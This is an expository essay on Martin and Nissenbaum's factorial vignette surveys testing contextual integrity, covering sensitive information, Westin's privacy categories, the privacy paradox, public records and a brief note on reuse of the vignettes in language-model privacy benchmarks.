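# Martin and Nissenbaum's survey tests of contextual integrity

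## The theory and the survey method

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, brought into legal scholarship in 2004 and set out at length in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, people have privacy when information about them moves in ways that suit the social setting it belongs to, whether or not the information is secret or under their control. From 2015 onwards, Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, who then taught at George Washington University's business school, tested the theory in three sets of surveys. *Measuring Privacy* (2017) covered information that people usually call sensitive, *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017) covered government records open to anyone, and *What Is It About Location?* (2020) covered location data gathered in public places.

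All three target the assumption, common in privacy law, that information about people is either private (or sensitive) and deserves protection, or public and open to anyone to collect and use as they like. Martin and Nissenbaum, in *Privacy of Public Data*, write that this dichotomy plays a defining role in regulation. In American constitutional law it underlies the plain view and third-party doctrines, under which people give up any expectation of privacy in what they do where others can see and in information they hand to a company. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives an everyday version of this reasoning: since other shoppers can see into a customer's cart, the customer has no complaint when a data broker (a company that gathers personal information from many places and sells it) collects the same facts.

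The dichotomy between public and private information can be a rule about what the law should protect or a hypothesis about what people expect, and a survey can test only the hypothesis. A legislature might keep the distinction simply because officials find it easy to apply, and no poll would refute that reason. But the hypothesis matters legally, because American courts ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If the hypothesis is right, then once we know whether a piece of information is public, nothing else about the case should change people's judgments much. Contextual integrity predicts that many other details will affect those judgments.

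### Five parameters and two steps

An information flow is the passing of information about someone from a sender to a recipient under certain conditions. A full description specifies five parameters. In a lecture, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) asks whether a professor may tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. The parameters of this flow are as follows.

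| Parameter | What it specifies | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | whom the information is about | a student |
| Sender | who passes it on | the student's professor |
| Recipient | who receives it | the department chair |
| Information type | what it is about | poor attendance |
| Transmission principle | the condition under which it passes | without the student's consent |

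If the chair is replaced by a company that is thinking of hiring the student, and the other four values stay the same, many people who would accept the first flow will object to the second, although the information is no more sensitive. Unlike the chair, the company has no part in the student's education.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Examples include consent, confidentiality, purchase, legal compulsion and reciprocity. Nissenbaum uses reciprocity to explain how a video camera in a street differs from a passer-by, who, as the camera's defenders point out, could see the same people. Those people can also see the passer-by, but they cannot see whoever watches the footage.

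An informational norm is a shared rule about which flows of information are appropriate in a context such as health care or banking. It may be a statute or an unwritten rule. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) uses "context" to mean a social domain with its own roles and purposes. She argues against interpretations, common among technology companies, that take the word to mean a technical platform, an industry or a business model. If a business model counts as a context, a company can rewrite the norms for its customers' data by changing how it makes money.

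Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter to the list of five, for how the recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

Applying the theory takes two steps. First, the analyst describes a flow by its five values and compares it with the existing norms of the context. A flow that breaks them violates contextual integrity on the face of it. A second step is needed because some useful new practices break existing norms, and some existing norms are bad. In this step the analyst asks whether the norm or the practice that breaks it is morally better, considering the interests of the people affected, general values such as fairness and political freedom, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of health care, since patients who fear exposure may lie to their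 doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same purposes can favour a flow that the patient dislikes, such as a report to public health officials. Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, presuming that they embody a settled compromise among interests, but she grants that critics may see them as little more than the preferences of the powerful.

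The surveys cover only the first step. Martin and Nissenbaum say in a footnote that they set aside questions of moral legitimacy, though these remain a defining part of the theory. So a finding that people accept a practice doesn't show that the practice is acceptable, since they may have got used to something that would fail the second step. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues against making the theory a legal standard and lists earlier critics, including Michael Birnhack and James Rule, who think it too ambiguous to give determinate results. Surveys can meet part of that objection by replacing an analyst's hunch about the norm with data, but they don't address Birnhack's complaint that many stages of the analysis require value judgments.

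### How a factorial vignette survey works

A factorial vignette survey asks people to rate many short scenarios whose details vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each detail. Peter Rossi and Steven Nock set out the approach in 1982, and the sociologist Guillermina Jasso later wrote the most quoted description of it, that it uncovers the "equations-inside-the-head" by which people judge. Martin had used vignettes in earlier work on online privacy, and then in a project on mobile apps with Katie Shilton of the University of Maryland. *Putting mobile application privacy in context* (Martin and Shilton, 2016) describes the method in detail, and the location surveys use much the same method.

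The researcher first chooses the factors, the details that will vary, and the levels of each factor, the values it can take. Martin and Nissenbaum based these choices on the theory. According to contextual integrity, privacy depends partly on who receives the information, so the recipient is a factor, with levels such as a bank or an employer.

Software then fills the blanks in a sentence template by drawing a level for each factor at random. In one mobile app scenario, the respondent updates a to-do list on a scheduling app, and the app store company collects the phone's contact list, keeps it for less than a week and uses it to show advertisements to the respondent's friends. The next scenario might involve a music app and location data. Outside the survey, such details occur together (banks mostly hold financial information), so nobody can tell from ordinary life which of them people mind.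 Random drawing varies the details separately, which makes it possible to distinguish their effects.

Respondents rate each vignette by moving a slider. In the location surveys, the slider ran from "Definitely Not OK" to "Definitely OK", which the researchers scored from −100 to +100. Each person rated 20 to 30 vignettes in the location surveys and 40 in the mobile surveys.

The last step is a regression of the ratings on the factors. In slightly tidied notation, Martin and Shilton use this equation:

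Yᵢⱼ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖVⱼₖ + Σₕ γₕRᵢₕ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Y is the rating that respondent i gives to vignette j, and β₀ is a constant. Each V stands for one level of a factor and equals 1 if that level appears in the vignette and 0 if it does not. Each R is a trait of the respondent, such as age or general trust in apps, and γ is its weight. The term u is the amount by which the respondent rates everything higher or lower than other people with the same traits, and e is the part of the rating that the other terms do not explain. Each factor also has a reference level, which has no V because the regression compares the other levels with it. Each β is the estimated change in the rating when one level replaces the reference level and all else stays the same.

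The professor example can be worked through with invented numbers. News of the student's absences goes either to the department chair (the reference level) or to a prospective employer, and either with the student's consent (the reference level) or without it. If we leave out the traits and the regression gives a constant of 40, a coefficient of −50 for the employer and one of −20 for missing consent, the typical respondent rates telling the chair with consent at +40, telling the employer with consent at −10, and telling the employer without consent at −30. Ana, whose lean is +10, would rate that last case at −20, and Ben, whose lean is −15, would rate it at −45. Their ratings differ, but the employer and the missing consent lower both by the same amounts.

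The intraclass correlation measures the disagreement between people like Ana and Ben. It is the share of the variance in ratings that lies between respondents, estimated from a model with no factors in it. If the variance between respondents were 900 and the variance among each respondent's own ratings were 2,100 (these numbers are also invented), the intraclass correlation would be 900 divided by 3,000, or 30%. The other 70% includes the effects of the factors, but also careless movements of the slider and quirks in how one person read one sentence, so it can't all be credited to context.

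The basic equation only adds separate effects, which limits it as a test of contextual integrity. In the equation, missing consent lowers the rating by 20 points whoever the recipient is. In the theory, the parameters work together, so consent might matter a great deal with an employer and very little with a department chair. Testing this requires interaction terms, which are extra coefficients for particular pairs of levels. Separate effects are enough to count against the dichotomy, but they are weak evidence for contextual integrity itself, because many rival theories also allow that several things matter.

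### The mobile app surveys

Martin and Shilton ran their surveys in four rounds between May 2013 and February 2014, recruiting respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They collected 77,480 rated vignettes. They report 1,915 respondents in their introduction, but their sample table adds up to 1,925, with 976 who judged targeted advertising and 949 who judged tracking. Respondents used a slider to rate how much they agreed that the app "meets my privacy expectations". The average rating was negative for both, at −18 for advertising and −43 for tracking.

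In the advertising scenarios, replacing demographic data (the reference level) with the phone's contact list lowered the rating by 70 points, and replacing it with images lowered it by 79. Using keywords instead raised it by 11. Age, sex, trust in apps and the belief that privacy is important together explained about 5% of the variation in the advertising ratings, against 26% for the type of information. In the tracking scenarios, these personal traits explained 7% and the type of information 3%. What the collector did with the data afterwards had the largest effect on the tracking ratings. Selling it to a data exchange lowered the rating by 47 points compared with using it to aim later advertisements at the same person. This looks like Datta's missing parameter, which was classed under transmission principles, but a sale also brings in a new recipient, so the 47 points can't be attributed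 to use alone. The intraclass correlation was 22.1% for advertising and 34.1% for tracking, which means that people differed from one another more over tracking.

The best evidence for the theory in these surveys comes from the interactions between factors. The category of app, which stood in for social context, explained only about a third of one percent of the variation in the advertising ratings by itself, but it reversed the effect of other details. For example, using location to choose advertisements raised ratings for weather and navigation apps and lowered them for social and gaming apps. Category is still a crude stand-in for context. The categories came largely from the app stores, and Nissenbaum rejects treating an industry as a context.

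*Why Experience Matters To Privacy*, a companion article by Martin and Shilton, splits the same respondents by how often they used apps. Each extra point of agreement that privacy is important lowered the advertising ratings of infrequent users by 0.37 points and those of the most frequent users by 0.19. The penalty for using contact lists was 60 points among infrequent users and 76 among the most frequent. Martin and Shilton take this to mean that experience teaches people the norms of a context. It may, but the study didn't assign people to use apps often or seldom, and heavy users might just have understood the scenarios better.

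Martin and Nissenbaum also fitted a separate equation to each person's 40 ratings and took a close fit to mean that the person was certain. The average R², the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the equation accounts for, was 0.84 for advertising. I would discount that figure heavily if it is an unadjusted R², because with 17 coefficients and 40 ratings, random slider movements would give an R² of about 0.44 on average.

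### What the ratings can and cannot show

Martin and Nissenbaum ask what is "OK" rather than what people would like because contextual integrity concerns entitlement, not preference. A taxpayer may prefer that the revenue service knew nothing of her income and still think it entitled to ask. The researchers want respondents to report what they take the norm to be, and concede that getting people to "cast an objective eye" needs more work. Their wording improves on that of the mobile surveys, where "my privacy expectations" could mean what I demand or what I have learned to predict, but a respondent can still easily read "OK" as "fine by me". An average rating is also not enough to establish a norm. A mean of zero could come from a population that does not care or from two camps at opposite ends of the slider, so one has to look at the spread as well.

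Martin and Nissenbaum claim that their method has two advantages over direct questions. First, people often cannot say which considerations drive their judgments, and the regression recovers the weights without asking them. This advantage follows from the design. Second, Martin and Nissenbaum think that people are less likely to give answers that make them look ethical or concerned when many details change at once. The worry about biased answers is reasonable. Braunstein, Granka and Staddon argue that a direct question about privacy can trigger an emotional reaction and a biased answer, and therefore propose indirect measures.

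Vignettes may not hide the topic well enough. Someone who rates thirty scenarios in a row, in which the recipient changes but the sentence structure doesn't, has a fair chance of working out what the researchers are studying. Walzenbach (2019), in *Hiding Sensitive Topics by Design?*, examined a rarer design in which the sensitive detail varies only between respondents, so that no one sees it change. Under that design, respondents without a religious denomination showed favouritism towards their own group, which people may prefer to conceal. The results on social desirability bias were mixed, but Walzenbach concludes that the rarer design is suitable for reducing it. Martin and Nissenbaum use the more common design. Their mobile surveys had an additional problem, because respondents stated how important privacy was to them before they saw any vignettes. In the location surveys, that question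 came afterwards.

If the wish to seem careful lowers all of a person's ratings equally, the bias ends up in the constant or in the respondent's lean, and the coefficients are unaffected. If it affects one level in particular, it distorts that level's coefficient. For example, respondents who know they are supposed to disapprove of data brokers may rate them lower than their private opinion warrants, and the excess will look like a real effect. Comparisons between levels are therefore safer than statements about how acceptable people find a practice overall, though some of the most quotable comparisons are also the most exposed to this bias.

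One strength of the method is random assignment, which means that if ratings fall when "employer" replaces "department chair", the change of wording caused the fall. But the ratings are slider positions for hypothetical cases, and Martin and Shilton acknowledge that they measure expressed preferences, which people do not always act on. Martin and Nissenbaum answer that people often have no idea how companies track and share their data, so those who behave carelessly may still care about privacy. Fatigue seems a smaller worry. The 40 mobile vignettes took about ten minutes, and Martin and Shilton found no sign of tiredness in the late ratings, though respondents took one or two vignettes to adjust.

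The researchers also choose the levels of each factor, which affects the size of the results. A recipient factor that ranges from a family doctor to a data broker will look more important than one that includes only two kinds of bank. A large number of ratings can also make trivial effects statistically significant. In the mobile surveys, replacing the app's own company with a third-party advertiser lowered ratings by about one point on a 200-point scale, with a p-value of 0.03.

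No study in the series varies all five parameters at once. Martin and Nissenbaum reasonably attribute this to limited resources and the demands of statistical analysis, but Nissenbaum elsewhere cites the first two surveys as showing that people appreciate all five, and the public records survey varied only three. The omission is a bigger problem for this theory than it would be for most others because, by Nissenbaum's account, a flow with missing values is ambiguous and different people will fill in those values differently. A respondent who reads nothing about consent may imagine it given or refused, and researchers cannot tell which from the ratings.

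## Sensitive information and types of people: "Measuring Privacy"

*Measuring Privacy*, the first of the three studies, re-examines two older ways of measuring public opinion about privacy. One is to ask people how sensitive various kinds of information are, and the other is to sort people by how much they care about privacy in general. Neither method specifies who receives the information or for what purpose. Martin and Nissenbaum wanted to know how well the older results held up when a survey included those details. They dated the article December 2015, posted it in January 2016, revised it that June and cite the printed version as 2017.

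### Pew's ratings and Westin's categories

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published its sensitivity ratings in 2014, the year after Edward Snowden began to reveal the scale of US government surveillance. The ratings ran from "very sensitive" to "not at all sensitive". *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists ten of the items and uses them to test language models. The ten include social security numbers, health and medications, the content of phone calls and emails, a person's location over time, political views and purchasing habits.

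Ratings of this kind support laws that protect only certain kinds of data. American law largely works this way. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago describe it as a patchwork, with narrow rules for health, credit, education, video and children's data and no general privacy statute. *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States*, a policy essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, draws the same distinction in arguing against further regulation. It maintains that most Americans want to keep health and financial records private but do not much value the privacy of "non-sensitive" information such as purchases and browsing histories.

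Alan Westin, a pioneer of privacy research, ran more than thirty surveys between 1978 and 2004. In 1995 he settled on an index of three statements. *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000* (Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues, 2014) lists the statements and his rules for sorting respondents.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Answer that counts as concerned |
| --- | --- |
| Consumers have lost all control over what companies do with their information | Agree |
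| Most businesses handle that information properly and in confidence | Disagree |
| Current laws and practices protect consumers' privacy reasonably well | Disagree |

Westin classifies people who give the concerned answer to all three as privacy fundamentalists, people who give it to none as unconcerned, and everyone else as pragmatists. In a 2001 survey, he found 34% fundamentalists, 58% pragmatists and 8% unconcerned.

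The reports on these surveys describe pragmatists as people who weigh the pros and cons of sharing information, look at the protections on offer and then decide. But none of the three statements is about weighing pros and cons. The answers can combine in eight ways, and six of them classify a person as a pragmatist, so the label covers anybody with mixed opinions about business and the law. Someone who trusts companies, thinks the law is weak and has never thought about a privacy notice is a pragmatist. Westin used other survey items to describe the groups more fully, but only the index determines which group a person belongs to.

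The categories support "notice and choice", in which companies tell people what they do with data and people accept or refuse. If the public divides into types with different preferences, any single rule will be too strict for the unconcerned and too lax for the fundamentalists, so letting each person choose seems better. A large middle group of people who choose carefully also makes notice and choice look workable. The Niskanen Center puts this group, the pragmatists, at about 50 to 65% of Americans and says they continually evaluate trade-offs, although it grants that they rely on rules of thumb and do not all read privacy policies.

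### What the survey found

Martin and Nissenbaum repeated the key parts of both older surveys with 569 respondents and added a factorial vignette survey. The vignettes varied who received the information and how the recipient used it, and respondents rated how well each vignette met their privacy expectations.

Martin and Nissenbaum found that how well the handling of "sensitive" information met expectations depended heavily on who received it and how it was used. They call these details confounding variables, which are factors that a study leaves out but that vary along with the supposed cause and also affect the result, so that researchers mistake their effect for that of the supposed cause.

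In vignettes that Mireshghallah and colleagues modelled on the study, a health insurer either uses a person's social security number to detect fraud or sells it to drug stores for marketing. In an example with invented ratings, people rate the fraud check at +10 and the sale at −90, and rate the same two uses of their purchasing habits at −20 and −60. Averaged over both uses, each kind of information scores −40. A pollster who asks only how sensitive each kind is leaves people to imagine a use. If they imagine the sale for social security numbers and the fraud check for purchasing habits, their answers will reflect −90 and −20. The pollster will then report a 70-point gap between the two kinds of information, although the gap comes entirely from the uses people imagined.

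The finding that use matters doesn't show that this happened in Pew's survey. It would have happened only if people pictured different uses for different kinds of information. If they pictured the same mix of uses for every kind, Pew's ranking could be right on average. Even then, the ratings would be a poor basis for a law that treats all uses of one kind of information alike, because an average can hide the difference between a use that nearly everyone accepts and one that nearly everyone rejects.

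Westin's categories mattered little compared with who received the information and how it was used. Even the unconcerned rated the vignettes, on average, as failing to meet their expectations. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people in all three categories share a "common vision" of what violates privacy.

The average depends on which scenarios the researchers wrote. Including more doctors and fewer marketers would probably have raised it, so it doesn't show that the unconcerned object to most of what happens to their data in daily life. It does fit badly with the usual description of them as people who think the benefits of giving companies information far outweigh the possible abuses. The abstract's phrase "relatively unimportant" is also consistent with some effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues report the result more strongly, as no statistically significant correlation between a respondent's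 category and their privacy preferences.

### Google's test of the categories

Researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon University had already tested whether Westin's index predicted what people said they would do. In early 2014, Woodruff and colleagues gave the index's three statements to workers on Mechanical Turk. They waited a week so that the statements would not influence later answers, then showed 884 of the workers three scenarios each from a set of 20. In one scenario, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing in return for the rights to all of a person's present and future medical records. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept on a five-point scale, then answered again after reading what the consequences would be, such as a cure for a deadly disease or the loss of a job.

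After a correction for the number of tests, fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned did not differ significantly on any of the 20 scenarios or the 74 outcomes. That alone is weak evidence, because each scenario had about 128 respondents, of whom only about 13 were unconcerned. Stronger evidence is that the categories accounted for an average of only 2% of the variance in answers to a scenario. Dividing 128 people into three groups at random would account for about 1.6%, so the index barely predicted what people said they would do. Sorting the same answers into three groups with a clustering algorithm instead of Westin's rules did little better.

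A second experiment applies Martin and Nissenbaum's point to the index itself. Westin's statements refer to "companies" and "businesses" in general. Woodruff and colleagues put them to 6,000 internet users, replacing the general words with a company's name for five-sixths of the users. With the original wording, 37% were fundamentalists and 5% unconcerned. When the statements named Amazon, 18% were fundamentalists and 25% unconcerned. When they named Walmart, 34% were fundamentalists and 16% unconcerned. A classification meant to describe the person therefore depends a good deal on which recipient the person has in mind.

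The index may fail because it measures the wrong thing, while individuals still differ in ways it misses. In the mobile app surveys, differences between respondents accounted for a fifth to a third of the variance in ratings. When Mireshghallah and colleagues had five people rate each of their vignettes, the average ratings closely followed those of the original study, with a mean correlation of 0.85 across their sensitivity and vignette questions. But agreement among the raters was low, at 0.19 for the plain vignettes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "common vision" is best understood as a claim about averages across Westin's groups, not as near-unanimity.

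Martin and Nissenbaum argue against notice and choice on the grounds that policy relies on consumer choice to accommodate variety among consumers, while their respondents agree about which uses are inappropriate. This is a good reply to anyone who defends notice and choice by pointing to Westin's three types. A defender could still point to differences between individuals, or say that people should decide about their own information even if most would decide the same way. The critique is strongest for practices that almost everyone rejects, including the unconcerned, because offering a choice mostly leaves each person to refuse separately when a general rule would make that unnecessary.

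### The privacy paradox

People tell pollsters that they care deeply about privacy, but they readily join frequent flyer programmes, fill in web forms and install apps. Opponents of regulation call this the privacy paradox. They treat behaviour as better evidence than poll answers and conclude that people value privacy, but not very much.

Martin and Nissenbaum reply that when people act, they respond to details of the situation, such as who is collecting the information and why. A survey question that leaves out those details is ambiguous, so there is no reason to expect the answer to match what the same person does in a particular shop or app. Someone who says her purchases are private but uses a supermarket loyalty card may not mind the supermarket knowing what she buys and still object to her insurer knowing.

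The study supports the part of this reply that concerns surveys, since its ratings changed with recipient and use. It did not measure behaviour, so the claim that actions depend on the same details remains a hypothesis. The second finding is also a problem for the reply. If specifying the situation resolved the paradox, we would expect people to approve of many of the specific situations they put up with every day, but even the unconcerned disapproved on average. Unless the vignettes were much worse than ordinary life, there is still a gap between what people think of a given practice and what they go along with. Woodruff and colleagues recount that Acquisti and Gross found such a gap on Facebook years earlier, when users publicly displayed the information they said they cared about protecting.

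Other explanations of the paradox don't depend on context in this way. Braunstein and colleagues suspect that direct questions about privacy inflate the concern that people report. Wittes and Kohse (2017), in *The privacy paradox II*, argue that technologies with a reputation for threatening privacy also provide it. A piece on Lawfare gives the example of a woman who reads *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a Kindle because it hides the book from fellow passengers and shop clerks, which may matter more to her than Amazon's data mining. The argument comes close to contextual integrity because it depends on who finds out, but it leads to a more relaxed view of the companies. Other researchers point to lack of information, biases in decision-making and a lack of convenient alternatives. These explanations can all be true, and the vignette ratings don't measure how much each contributes.

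Martin (2020), in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox*, challenges the sceptics' assumption that people who hand over information have given up any claim to its privacy or traded that claim for some benefit. In four surveys of just under 400 people each, respondents rated how far they trusted hypothetical websites that had already collected their data. In the first survey, using the data to improve the site raised trust by 14 points compared with using it to place advertisements. In the second, using it to send advertising to a person's friends and contacts lowered trust by 47 points, even though the scenario also mentioned a benefit. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop caring once a company has their data. However, the wording weakens the test, because in every scenario the site "silently collects" the information, which poorly describes someone knowingly handing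 it over.

Martin also ran a trust game, an experiment in which people decide whether to deal with a partner who could let them down. She reports that privacy violations reduced people's willingness to engage with a firm much as security violations did. Because the game measures behaviour, this suggests that people who know what a firm has done will act on it. Outside the experiment they often don't know, so the result helps to explain why people's behaviour can differ from their privacy concerns, but it doesn't show that everyday behaviour follows the norms.

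### Later surveys in five countries

Both of Martin and Nissenbaum's findings come from a single survey, and later researchers have used the same method elsewhere. Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, showed 32 vignettes each to 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people in May 2019. In both countries, concern depended on who used the data, what they inferred from it and why they wanted it. The type of data had a significant effect only among the Americans, which counts against any fixed ranking of information by sensitivity. The two countries' norms also differed. The Dutch were less concerned when the purpose was fighting terrorism than when it was reducing the spread of disease, the reference purpose, but the Americans were not.

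The survey suggests the opposite about types of people. Respondents who worried more about privacy on their phones were more concerned about the vignettes, with a coefficient of 0.49 among Americans and 0.37 among the Dutch. Changing one detail of a vignette made a difference of at most 0.48 in the United States (between building a national database of citizens and improving traffic flow) and 0.26 in the Netherlands (between an employer's HR department and law enforcement). A coefficient for an attitude scale isn't strictly comparable with one for a changed detail, and two features of the design favoured the attitudes. Respondents answered the privacy questions first, and the Americans' average concern was already 4.2 out of 5, which left the vignettes little room to raise it. Still, it seems that a person's general outlook can matter a good deal when the questions fit the subject better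 than Westin's do.

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, surveyed about 1,700 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022 and repeated the survey in May 2023. Respondents judged whether it was appropriate to use data for research or public planning. The type of data affected their judgments more than any other detail. People accepted the use of health data most readily, ahead of smartphone location and, in Germany and Spain, household energy use. If sensitivity belonged to the information itself, people should have been less willing to accept the use of health data. But those who considered a given type of data more sensitive did accept its use less, so sensitivity still mattered to some extent.

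The size of the effect is uncertain because Gerdon matched the purposes to the data types to keep the scenarios plausible. In the scenarios, for example, researchers used health data to study diseases, and planners used location data for infrastructure. Part of the apparent effect of health data may therefore be approval of medical research, the same kind of confounding that Martin and Nissenbaum criticized in older surveys.

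General privacy concern lowered acceptance in all three countries, even after Gerdon accounted for the details of the scenarios. He concludes that general attitudes are still worth measuring alongside specific ones. His results also bear on notice and choice, because acceptance differed little overall between scenarios where people had to agree before anyone used their data and scenarios where they merely had the right to refuse. Every scenario gave them some way to say no, so this doesn't show that they would be content without one.

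### Reuse in tests of language models

Mireshghallah and colleagues turned the study's questions into the first two levels of ConfAIde, a benchmark that tests whether language models judge privacy as people do. GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.86 on how sensitive kinds of information are, but at only 0.47 on vignettes that specify a recipient and a use. The harder levels, which do not come from the study, test whether a model can keep a secret. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, still scores models on 196 of the vignette items, and *PrivAct* (2026) reports that training models to protect privacy when they act improves their results on the harder levels. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), four small open models gave away the secret in 24 to 39% of 270 scenarios, although a simple classifier could detect the relevant privacy concept perfectly from their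 internal activity. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their leak rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

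## Public records: information that anyone may look up

*Measuring Privacy* dealt with information that people call private. For their second study, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Martin and Nissenbaum chose information that is public by law. American agencies keep open records of voter registration, marriages, criminal convictions and home ownership. In many places, anyone can also look up divorces, contractors' licences, jail inmates and campaign donations. If people's expectations depended only on whether information is public or private, they should have few objections to the use of such records, whoever supplies them.

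Agencies have good reasons to open these records. Property records let buyers check who owns a house and what similar houses sold for. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld mandatory disclosure of political donations because it shows voters whose interests a candidate may serve, deters corruption and helps officials enforce campaign finance law.

For a long time, the effort of looking somebody up limited how many people did it. *Sunlight or sunburn* (Munson, Avrahami and colleagues, 2012) describes how this changed for campaign donations. People used to see donation totals in news reports or request particular records, often in person at a county clerk's office. Then websites such as the Huffington Post's FundRace let them browse donors on a map or see what their Facebook friends had given. Some donors received death threats after their donations appeared online, and other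 donors' employers faced boycotts.

Open data programmes went further by releasing whole files. In 2013, President Obama ordered federal agencies to make open, machine-readable formats the default for government information. By September 2016, the federal portal Data.gov listed 40 states and 48 cities and counties with their own online repositories. A company can copy everyone's entry at once from a machine-readable file, which no visitor to a clerk's office could do. Altman, Wood and colleagues, in *Towards a Modern Approach to Privacy-Aware Government Data Releases*, report growing concern that agencies' safeguards for such releases are incomplete and inconsistent.

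### Who supplies the information

Martin and Nissenbaum had 992 respondents each rate how "OK" the situations in 40 vignettes were, for a total of 39,680 ratings. Nissenbaum gives the scale as −100 to +100. The vignettes varied three factors, including the source, which is whoever supplies the information to the recipient.

| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Information type | criminal record, marital status, voting record, house value |
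| Recipient | bank, employer, car dealer, party guest |
| Source | the person concerned, online government records, a data broker |

In one of the 48 combinations, a car dealer gets a customer's marital status from a data broker. Each combination received more than 800 ratings on average, enough to study how the factors work together as well as separately.

The source had the largest effect. The main coefficients are as follows.

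| Change in the vignette | Change in rating |
| --- | --- |
| Data broker instead of asking the person | −65.40 |
| Online government records instead of asking the person | −37.67 |
| Bank instead of car dealer | +23.27 |
| Criminal record instead of house value | +19.15 |
| Voting record instead of house value | −24.73 |

People trust a bank with such information more than they trust a car dealer, which adds 23.27 points to the bank's score, but using a broker instead of asking the person subtracts 65.40. A bank that uses a broker therefore scores about 42 points below a car dealer that asks the person for the same information.

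The 65-point penalty overstates respondents' objection to brokers in particular. A person who is asked directly learns of the enquiry and can refuse to answer, which is not the case when the information comes from a broker or a government website. The source factor therefore also changes what the theory calls the transmission principle. A respondent who dislikes it when people go behind someone's back will give lower ratings to both brokers and government websites.

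The comparison between the two indirect sources avoids this problem. Replacing online government records with a data broker lowers the rating by 27.73 points, although nobody asks the person in either case. This is the study's best evidence against the dichotomy, under which it should not matter whether a public fact comes from a county website or from a company that copied it. Some of the gap may come from the poor reputation of the words "data broker", or from a suspicion that brokers' copies are out of date. Even so, respondents did not treat the information as free for anyone to pass on. In their summary of the working paper in *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), a digest from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Martin and Nissenbaum report that respondents judged every situation with a broker as the immediate source inappropriate. Brokers were also rated worst in their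 later location surveys.

### Who receives what

The main coefficients are averages, so they don't show the large interaction between recipient and information type. An employer scores 47.07 points above a car dealer when the information is a criminal record, but 23.34 points below when it is the value of a house. The gap shifts by about 70 points, so no single ranking of recipients from most to least trusted can be right for both kinds of information.

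This pattern supports contextual integrity more directly than the separate effects do. It isn't decisive, because it also fits a simpler rule that people may learn what is relevant to a decision they have to make. An employer can claim to need to know about an applicant's conviction for theft, but hardly about the price of the applicant's house. The relevance rule doesn't explain the effect of the source, though, since a conviction is just as relevant to the job when the employer learns of it from a broker.

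The interaction also helps to explain an odd result in the table, that people find it more acceptable to pass on a criminal record than the value of a house. Criminal records sound more sensitive, and a poll about sensitivity would probably give the opposite order. But employers were one of only four recipients. If the bank and the party guest resembled the car dealer in this respect, the 70-point shift for employers, spread over four recipients, would add about 17.6 points to the average for criminal records, which is nearly all of the 19.15. If the recipients had included neighbours and journalists instead of employers and banks, criminal records might well have scored below house values.

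Hiring practice also differs from the vignettes. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who wants a background report from a screening company must first tell the applicant and get written permission. The employer therefore asks the person and then buys the record from a company, two steps that the survey treats as alternatives. The broker's coefficient doesn't measure how people would rate the two together.

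The low ratings for voting records also call for caution. The public record shows whether someone is registered and often whether they voted, but never whom they voted for. A respondent who took "voting record" to mean a person's choices on the ballot would have good reason to object. People do confuse the two. One of Munson and colleagues' respondents wanted campaign donations to be private "like the secret ballot", although donations have never had that protection.

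### Ease of access

In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal history even though the separate entries were public in courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people had while their records were scattered. The ruling rejected a version of a common argument for putting records online, which is that making already public records easier to find takes away no protection.

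Martin and Nissenbaum examined whether people think it is acceptable to obtain information when it is easy to get. They found that the ratings did not depend on how easy respondents thought access was. Respondents thought marital status was easy to find, for example, but still judged it "Not OK" to obtain it in some of the situations. This is evidence against inferring permission from availability. But the vignettes did not vary how hard the records were to reach, so the results don't show that obscurity is worthless. Someone may think it wrong for a car dealer to look up a customer's marital status even if it is easy, and still be glad when it is difficult.

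Relative to asking the person directly, respondents under 35 were more critical of data brokers and online government records than older respondents were. Martin and Nissenbaum take this to refute the belief that people who grew up with the internet don't care about privacy. The finding does count against that belief, but it concerns only the gap between how respondents judged these sources and how they judged asking directly. The gap could be larger among younger people because they dislike brokers more, because they mind a direct question less, or both.

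### An earlier survey of donors and homeowners

Munson and colleagues had asked how open records of political donations and property sales should be. On 4 and 5 November 2008, around the day of the presidential election, they posted a questionnaire to 1,000 households in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana, in neighbourhoods where at least one household had made a political donation. The questionnaire included screenshots of websites that displayed such records. They received 134 replies.

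| Details should be | Property sales | Campaign donations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| public and open online, as now | 57% | 53% |
| public, with restricted online access | 20% | 15% |
| public, but not online | 12% | 18% |
| not public | 12% | 13% |

For each kind of record, about a third of Munson and colleagues' respondents wanted the information to stay public but be harder to reach, so ease of access did matter to them. This is compatible with Martin and Nissenbaum's result, because Martin and Nissenbaum asked whether a particular recipient may obtain a fact from a particular source, while Munson and colleagues asked how the government should publish it.

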